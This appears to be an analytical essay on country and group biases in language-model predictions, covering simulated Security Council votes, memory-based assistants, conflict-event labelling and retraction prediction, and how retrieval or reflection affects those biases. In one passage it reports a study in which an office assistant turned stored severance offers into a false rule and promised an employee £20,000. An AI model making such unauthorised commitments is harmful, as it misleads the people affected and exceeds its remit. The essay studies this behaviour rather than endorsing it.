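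Suppose the prompt has two past questions marked "false". On one, the model scored "true" at 12.2 and "false" at 8.0, a shortfall of 4.2. On the other, it favoured "false", so there was no shortfall. The average is 2.1. If the new question scores 10 for "true" and 9 for "false", the correction raises "false" to 11.1 and the answer changes. (The published formula subtracts the shortfall, which would make the lean worse, so the sign is presumably a slip.)

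With the full method, the model marked 3,522 of the 6,000 questions as answerable, and the accuracy of these judgements rose from 50.0% to 66.9%, compared with 70.2% for a separately trained classifier. Most of the skew disappeared, but about a third of the judgements were still wrong. When the marks were "1" and "2" instead of "true" and "false", the number of questions marked as answerable fell from 5,986 to 2,352, so the model went too far and underrated its ability.

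Most of the benefit came from the past questions. Averaged over three question sets, the complete system answered 53.7% of questions correctly, compared with 53.1% without the score adjustment and 46.1% without the past questions. It still answered 52.5% correctly when given the same 20 randomly chosen past questions every time. The past questions may have helped mainly by showing the model that "false" was often the right answer.

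A list of successes and failures can correct a simple bias such as overconfidence. It would probably do less for a model playing the role of France, whose votes depend on the issue. A list showing that half of the model's guesses were wrong wouldn't identify which assumptions to change.

### How a false lesson gets reused

When a model writes an explanation of its mistake, it has to guess the cause, and several causes will usually fit. A model told that Russia voted for the 2016 resolution against Israeli settlements might infer that Russia supports texts critical of Israel, or that Russia votes for texts the United States won't support. Both explain the vote, but they could lead to different predictions about an American draft that criticises Israel.

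The model may also justify a recorded answer that is wrong. In an example from Tong and colleagues, the question is which meridian crosses Europe, Africa, Asia and North America, among other places. The recorded answer is the Cimarron meridian, a surveyors' line in Oklahoma. PaLM 2 had answered the 180th meridian, which is also wrong. In its explanation, PaLM 2 correctly noted that the 180th meridian runs mainly through the Pacific and stressed the importance of checking facts, but it did not question the recorded answer.

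A false lesson can do more damage than a single wrong outcome because it is often worded as a general rule. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that stores summaries of its work. Two emails offered one employee £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The assistant summarised the two offers as a range for European staff, then promised £20,000 to a third employee who asked what to expect.

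Al-Tawaha and colleagues measured such failures by giving an assistant the same requests with and without its memory, and counting the cases where it went wrong only with memory. The failure rate tended to rise as the memory grew, even though nobody had tried to plant anything harmful in it. They deliberately used many requests likely to cause trouble, so the trend is more informative than the rates themselves.

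Choi and colleagues' method limits this risk by starting each new draft with an empty history, so a false note doesn't carry over to other drafts. However, the model must reflect on the same past case again whenever the search returns it, and it may well repeat the same mistake in its explanation.

A system that keeps its lessons needs a way to find the bad ones. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tests lessons that people have already confirmed to be misleading. The researchers run a task with the original lesson, without it, and with its false claim corrected, while keeping the other retrieved lessons the same. Reviewers who don't know which version they are seeing check whether the expected error recurs. Comparing the results with and without the original lesson shows whether it causes the error, and the corrected version shows whether the lesson is worth repairing. The researchers run each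 version 60 times on selected cases and treat the differences as descriptive, so the test can't show how common such errors are in ordinary use.

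## Does matching the record remove the bias?

In the Security Council experiment, the correction moved GPT-4o-mini's vote totals for the United States close to the record but did not improve its predictions. Without the correction, the model cast about 49 votes in favour and 11 against, with 5 abstentions. With it, the totals were 37, 25 and 4, compared with real totals of 33, 27 and 6. Its weighted F1 went from 0.60 to 0.59.

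### Right totals, wrong votes

The last column helps show what the vote totals hide. It gives the average score a model would get if it cast the same totals but assigned the votes to drafts at random. This score follows from the totals that Choi and colleagues published.

| Model and country | For / against / abstain | Real totals | Weighted F1 | Same totals at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as US, unaided | 49 / 11 / 5 | 33 / 27 / 6 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
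| GPT-4o-mini as US, corrected | 37 / 25 / 4 | 33 / 27 / 6 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Mistral as Russia, unaided | 9 / 19 / 38 | 32 / 32 / 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Mistral as Russia, corrected | 32 / 10 / 24 | 32 / 32 / 2 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini as Russia, unaided | 3 / 63 / 0 | 32 / 32 / 2 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o-mini as Russia, corrected | 14 / 47 / 5 | 32 / 32 / 2 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Mistral's votes as Russia are the clearest example of a model matching the recorded total while getting worse at telling the drafts apart. The correction raised its votes in favour from 9 to 32, exactly the recorded number, but its F1 fell considerably, to roughly what random assignment would give.

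Only Mistral's total of votes in favour matched Russia's record. Mistral voted against 10 drafts, while Russia had opposed 32. Mistral's signed score, where a positive number means the model made a country too supportive, went from −4.8 to +11.0. The bias had changed direction and grown, which someone who checked only the votes in favour would miss.

The reverse happened when GPT-4o-mini voted as Russia. After the correction, it still opposed far too many drafts, but it got much better at identifying the ones Russia supported.

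Vote totals don't show whether each vote was predicted for the right draft, and weighted F1 ignores the direction and size of mistakes. If Russia vetoed a draft, predicting an abstention is as wrong under F1 as predicting support. Which measure matters more depends on the use. DeepSeek-R1's totals for the United States were 35, 29 and 2, about as close to the record as the corrected GPT-4o-mini's, but its F1 was higher, at 0.73. Either model would do for estimating how often the United States opposes drafts like these, but DeepSeek-R1 is clearly the better choice for predicting its next vote.

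The published totals also give the signed score for every model and country, before and after the correction.

| Model | US | UK | France | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +16.0 → +3.3 | +20.2 → +9.9 | +17.2 → +11.4 | −30.0 → −16.5 | −30.0 → −11.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +21.0 → +19.7 | +21.3 → +18.9 | +19.0 → +19.0 | +1.8 → +9.8 | +9.2 → +13.0 |
| Mistral Small | +24.5 → +17.9 | +19.8 → +14.5 | +17.0 → +16.7 | −4.8 → +11.0 | +4.0 → +7.3 |
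| Qwen 2.5 72B | +22.0 → +20.9 | +20.5 → +16.7 | +18.5 → +18.2 | +12.0 → +11.5 | +10.5 → +12.2 |

The skew shrank in 14 of the 20 cases, though some of the changes were tiny. F1 rose in six of those 14, fell in seven and stayed the same in one, so a smaller skew did not reliably mean better predictions. Nearly all of the reduction came from GPT-4o-mini, whose average skew fell from 22.7 to 10.5. The average for the other three models was 15.1 both before and after.

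### The same models lean differently in other tests

Choi and colleagues also asked the four models about the countries directly. In one test, a model had to choose which of two permanent members was more irresponsible, either in general or in one of the Council's functions, such as investigating disputes. In another, it ranked all five by their association with a term such as "chemical weapons", and the researchers used its reasons to judge whether the association was positive or negative.

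The models' answers to the direct questions leaned against the United States, which ranked first or second for irresponsibility in 32 of 44 combinations of model and question type. But in the association test the United States scored positively in 26 of 28 combinations, and in the votes every model portrayed it as more supportive of drafts than it had been. Qwen's answers and associations were both critical of China, but it gave China 43 votes in favour when China had cast 33.

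GPT-4o-mini refused to choose between countries more often than any other model, and Choi and colleagues rated it the most robust on the direct questions. But it had the two largest skews in the unaided votes, so an audit that relied on direct questions could have approved the model with the worst voting bias.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A model could consistently regard the United States as irresponsible and still overestimate how many drafts the country supports. There is also no agreed answer to which country is more irresponsible, so the direct questions can reveal a consistent lean but not how far it is from the truth.

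The researchers tested their correction only on votes. It works only through the voting history in the prompt, so it shouldn't affect the answer to a direct question asked without that history. Including the history might change the answer, but perhaps for the worse. A record of American vetoes could make a model's simulated votes more accurate but also make the model even more likely to call the United States irresponsible.

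In Chupilkin's study of the General Assembly, models also judged resolutions without playing any country. Of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and both China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, GPT-5 supported 96.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 83.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 65.2% and the DeepSeek model 36.1%. On resolutions since 2001, GPT-5 agreed with China more often than with any other permanent member of the Security Council, partly because both support most resolutions. A method that gives more weight to votes that divide countries put GPT-5 closest to Russia.

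This may help explain why models overestimate American support for draft resolutions. A model that rates a text's stated principles favourably may also predict approval from a country it rates as well-meaning. This explanation is speculative because the two studies used different models and different kinds of resolution. A voting record cannot supply the right answer when a model is giving its own opinion.

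### Five tests with explicit baselines

In an October 2026 follow-up, Choi and colleagues tried to address the lack of right answers by defining an unbiased result for each test. They gave five tasks to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B.

| Task | Unbiased result | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more irresponsible or uncooperative of two countries | A ranking based on real votes | Every model treated China worse than its baseline on 6 of 8 Council functions, and the UK better on 6 or 7 |
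| Rank countries by their contribution to an issue, or as the worst actor | A ranking based on real votes | Every model treated the US better than its baseline on 6 or 7 of 7 topics, and China worse on 6 or 7 |
| Vote as a country on 66 failed drafts | The country's real votes | Every model made the US, UK and France too supportive |
| Guess which country vetoed a resolution that had really passed | No country, since nobody vetoed it | Three models mostly blamed Russia, and GPT-4o-mini mostly blamed the US |
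| Write neutral headlines about a draft | Headlines equally close to supportive and hostile ones | Every model leaned slightly against Russia and towards France |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models generally lean against China and Russia and towards the three Western members. They didn't retest the correction, so we don't know whether it would reduce bias in the other four tasks. The voting results also add less evidence than they seem to, because the scores for GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral match those implied by the first study's totals and so probably come from the same runs.

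The researchers also extended the voting task to ten countries with temporary seats. The models made most of these countries slightly too supportive too, but did not divide them as sharply as they divided the Western permanent members from Russia and China. Part of the apparent friendliness towards the West may therefore be a general tendency to vote in favour.

The veto task has a questionable baseline. No country vetoed these resolutions, so Choi and colleagues count every accusation as bias. But the model is told in the prompt that one of the five permanent members did, and in the data Russia voted against more failed drafts than any other member of that group. A model making its best guess could name Russia nearly every time without any prejudice. Mistral named Russia in about 89% of cases. GPT-4o-mini's answers are harder to explain this way, because it named the United States about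 60% of the time.

The rankings in the first two tasks involve more value choices. A language model first decides which functions or topics each draft concerns. A vote in favour then earns 0.5 points, an abstention 0, and a vote against −1. Finally, the score takes account of how active the country was in drafting:

vote in favour = 0.5 × (1 − s)

vote against = −1 × s

Here s is the share of relevant drafts that the country helped to write, and a small minimum keeps the multiplier above zero. Suppose two countries each vote for ten drafts and against ten. The one that helped to write 40% of the drafts scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the one that helped to write 10% scores 4.5 − 1 = +3.5.

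Choi and colleagues reason that supporting one's own draft is partly self-interested, and that opposition means more from a country active on the subject. One could just as reasonably argue that a country is less cooperative if it blocks other countries' drafts and writes none of its own. The scoring also assumes that supporting a draft is constructive, even if the draft is one-sided.

These choices don't determine the whole ranking. Simply subtracting votes against from votes in favour puts France first with 25, followed by China with 21, the UK with 18, the US with 6 and Russia with 0. The adjusted scores give a similar order, though China often moves ahead of France.

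Whether the models seem biased against the United States depends on the baseline. In the first study, their direct answers seemed biased against it. The new baseline also ranks it near the bottom, so similar answers now look neutral or too favourable. Rankings can also hide bias. Russia was already last on five of the eight functions, so no model could score as biased against it on those five.

### Where a country bias comes from

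If a model makes Russia too hostile because it has read too little about Russian diplomacy, showing it the record is an obvious remedy. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, give a reason to doubt that missing information is always the cause. They compared seven base models, trained only to predict text, with the chat versions that developers made from them through further training (post-training).

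The models judged disputes between two countries. In one dispute, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace, and the other country shoots it down. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' names to cancel any effect of their order.

The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B showed no significant lean for or against China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. After post-training, the three Western developers' models all moved against China, while three of the four Chinese developers' models moved towards it. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, though, and with only seven developers the pattern could be due to chance. Base models may also have preferences that this kind of test doesn't reveal, so the evidence that the bias comes from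 post-training is much stronger for Qwen than for models in general.

Qwen was still biased when Bladon and Bent used invented countries, favouring the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least. A model cannot be missing facts about a country that doesn't exist, so retrieving a better record is hardly the natural way to correct this bias.

Prompts can help with a bias from post-training. Adding one sentence that told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible lowered its odds of favouring China on the "more justifiably" question from about 22:1 to 4:1. On the "less justifiably" question, its odds of blaming the other country fell from about 22:1 to 7:1, so a large bias remained in both cases. The language of the prompt also mattered. Mistral leaned against France in English and towards it in French, although its English results are less reliable because it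 often didn't begin with a clear choice.

Brief reasoning before the answer reduced Qwen's lean towards China but greatly increased the lean against China in Google's Gemma and Zhipu's GLM. Reflection has had similarly uneven results elsewhere, although these models were explaining a first answer rather than reviewing an earlier one.

Bladon and Bent's results suggest that retrieving past cases or reflecting on known outcomes could reduce a bias from post-training while leaving its source in place. But they didn't test either method. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and their question was about justified conduct, which is quite different from predicting a vote.

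### When the record itself is uneven

A model can also be trained on the record, which might be more thorough than showing it a few cases. Muki and Owolabi (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, using reports of political violence in Nigeria and Cameroon. They compared four small general models with two they had trained on 81,104 events from ACLED, a widely used database of armed conflict. The models sorted 1,000 events from each country into six types, including battles between armed groups and violence against civilians.

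The general models tended to mistake battles for attacks on civilians. In Cameroon, Gemma did this with 62 of 339 battles but never mistook any of the 362 attacks for a battle. Specialised training almost eliminated the problem. One trained model mistook two battles for attacks and one attack for a battle, while the second mistook one battle for an attack and three attacks for battles.

In Nigeria, the two trained models still labelled events involving state forces as violence against civilians 30.7 and 31.7 percentage points less often than events involving other armed groups. Muki and Owolabi interpret this as a bias in favour of the state and call for training that makes the rates more equal.

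However, most of this gap must come from the record. The sample had equal numbers of state and non-state events, and the trained models labelled about 97% of the 1,000 Nigerian events correctly. Even if all of the roughly 30 mistakes widened the gap, they would account for only about 6 points of it. ACLED's own labels must therefore differ between the two groups by at least 25 points.

Whether the gap is unfair depends on why the labels differ. Non-state groups in the sample may really have attacked civilians more often, in which case equal rates would make the data less accurate. Or state violence may be harder to document, and the models may have learned to miss it. We can't tell which explanation is right from how closely the models match the labels.

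The models' mistakes give better evidence of favouritism. In Nigeria, one trained model missed attacks on civilians by state forces 6.6 percentage points more often than attacks by other groups. But in Cameroon, the other trained model was 8.4 percentage points more likely to label a state event as violence against civilians when it wasn't. So the trained models still made some unequal errors, but these didn't consistently favour the state.

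Muki and Owolabi also put labelled examples in the prompt, which is closer to retrieving past cases. The table shows the lean in Cameroon, meaning the percentage of battles mistaken for attacks on civilians minus the percentage of attacks on civilians mistaken for battles.

| Model | No examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +18.3 | +4.0 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +10.3 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
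| Mistral 7B | +3.1 | +9.2 | +10.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +2.5 | +1.6 | +10.4 |

Five examples reduced the lean in two models and increased it in the other two. Llama's lean almost disappeared, partly because it began making the opposite mistake. It labelled 12 battles as attacks, down from 35, but also labelled 13 attacks as battles, up from 0. The total number of these errors fell from 35 to 25, a much smaller drop than the drop in the lean.

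### Less bias, but much worse predictions

Retrieval can also reduce a measured bias by making a model's judgements less informative. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, trained a model to predict which medical papers journals would retract. The model read each paper's title and abstract, and information about the reputation of its authors, their institutions and the journal.

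To detect bias, the researchers compared predictions for papers with similar titles and abstracts but different reputations. They found 1,489 cases of bias across 2,192 test papers, counting author, institution and journal bias separately. Most cases involved papers in low-ranked journals. They then gave the model related articles from the medical database PubMed so it could check a paper's claims against other research.

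| Method | F1 (out of 100) | Bias cases, low reputation | Bias cases, high reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2 | 1,459 | 30 |
| With retrieved articles | 49.9 | 183 | 93 |
| Debate between models | 73.5 | 1,027 | 8 |

Retrieval cut the number of bias cases by 81.5%, but F1 fell by 26 points. A system that predicted retraction for every paper would have an F1 of about 47 on the same data and show no bias by this measure, because it would treat every paper alike. The drop in bias cases may therefore mean only that the model had become bad at distinguishing papers. Retrieval also tripled the number of bias cases involving high reputations, so it didn't reduce every kind of bias.

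Reducing bias doesn't have to lower accuracy this much. The debate method, in which one model argues for a paper, another argues against it and a third decides, removed 30.5% of the cases and lowered F1 by less than 3 points. The experiment also doesn't show what effect past cases would have, because the retrieved articles were all legitimate papers and the model didn't see examples of retractions with their outcomes.

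The two standards of bias can conflict. Adding information about reputation raised F1 from 66.5 to 76.2, so it helped the model match the record of retractions. But this information could also lead the model to distrust sound work by new researchers. One of the doctors who reviewed the model's explanations objected to discrediting an author for a low citation score, adding that "everyone has to start somewhere".

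### Should history be the standard?

There is a strong case for using history to predict a vote. A model that gave every country the same ideal vote would be useless to a diplomat who wants to know how Russia will vote. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that enforcing an ideal of equality can make models less realistic. People can also check a prediction against the record without first agreeing on what Russia ought to do.

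Even here, past votes are only evidence about future ones, because a government can change its policy. A model that has learned the old pattern too well may miss the change, but the next recorded vote will still show whether its prediction was right.

With loan decisions, by contrast, a model can match the record perfectly and still treat one group worse. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 70 in each group would repay. A lender approves 60 people from the first group and 30 from the second. A model that reproduces every decision has perfect accuracy and no skew by the measures used for votes. But it refuses at least 40 people in the second group who would have repaid, and may refuse as few as 10 in the first.

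Storing whether borrowers repaid, instead of what the lender decided, would help because repayment is evidence about the borrower. But the lender can observe repayment only from people it lent to. If it wrongly refused someone, the store has no outcome that would reveal the mistake, and a model that learns from the store may repeat it.

Reflection with outcomes could make this worse. If the model had correctly judged that a refused applicant was creditworthy, it would have to explain why it should have said no. The unfair decision would then appear in the prompt twice, as an outcome and as a lesson.

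There are still good arguments for giving history some weight in recommendations. Following earlier decisions helps treat similar people alike, and experienced decision-makers may have noticed things that written rules leave out. Ignoring the record also means somebody has to choose an ideal to replace it. The scoring of votes for and against shows how easily debatable values can enter a baseline that looks objective.

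These arguments are weaker when courts have treated similar people differently. If courts have given one group longer sentences for comparable crimes, following precedent continues the inconsistency that precedent is supposed to prevent. A defence lawyer might still want an accurate prediction of the sentence a client faces, including the effect of any unfairness. But if a judge received the same number as a recommendation, the unfairness would become part of the advice. Testing the model against past sentences would not distinguish the accurate prediction from the unfair recommendation.
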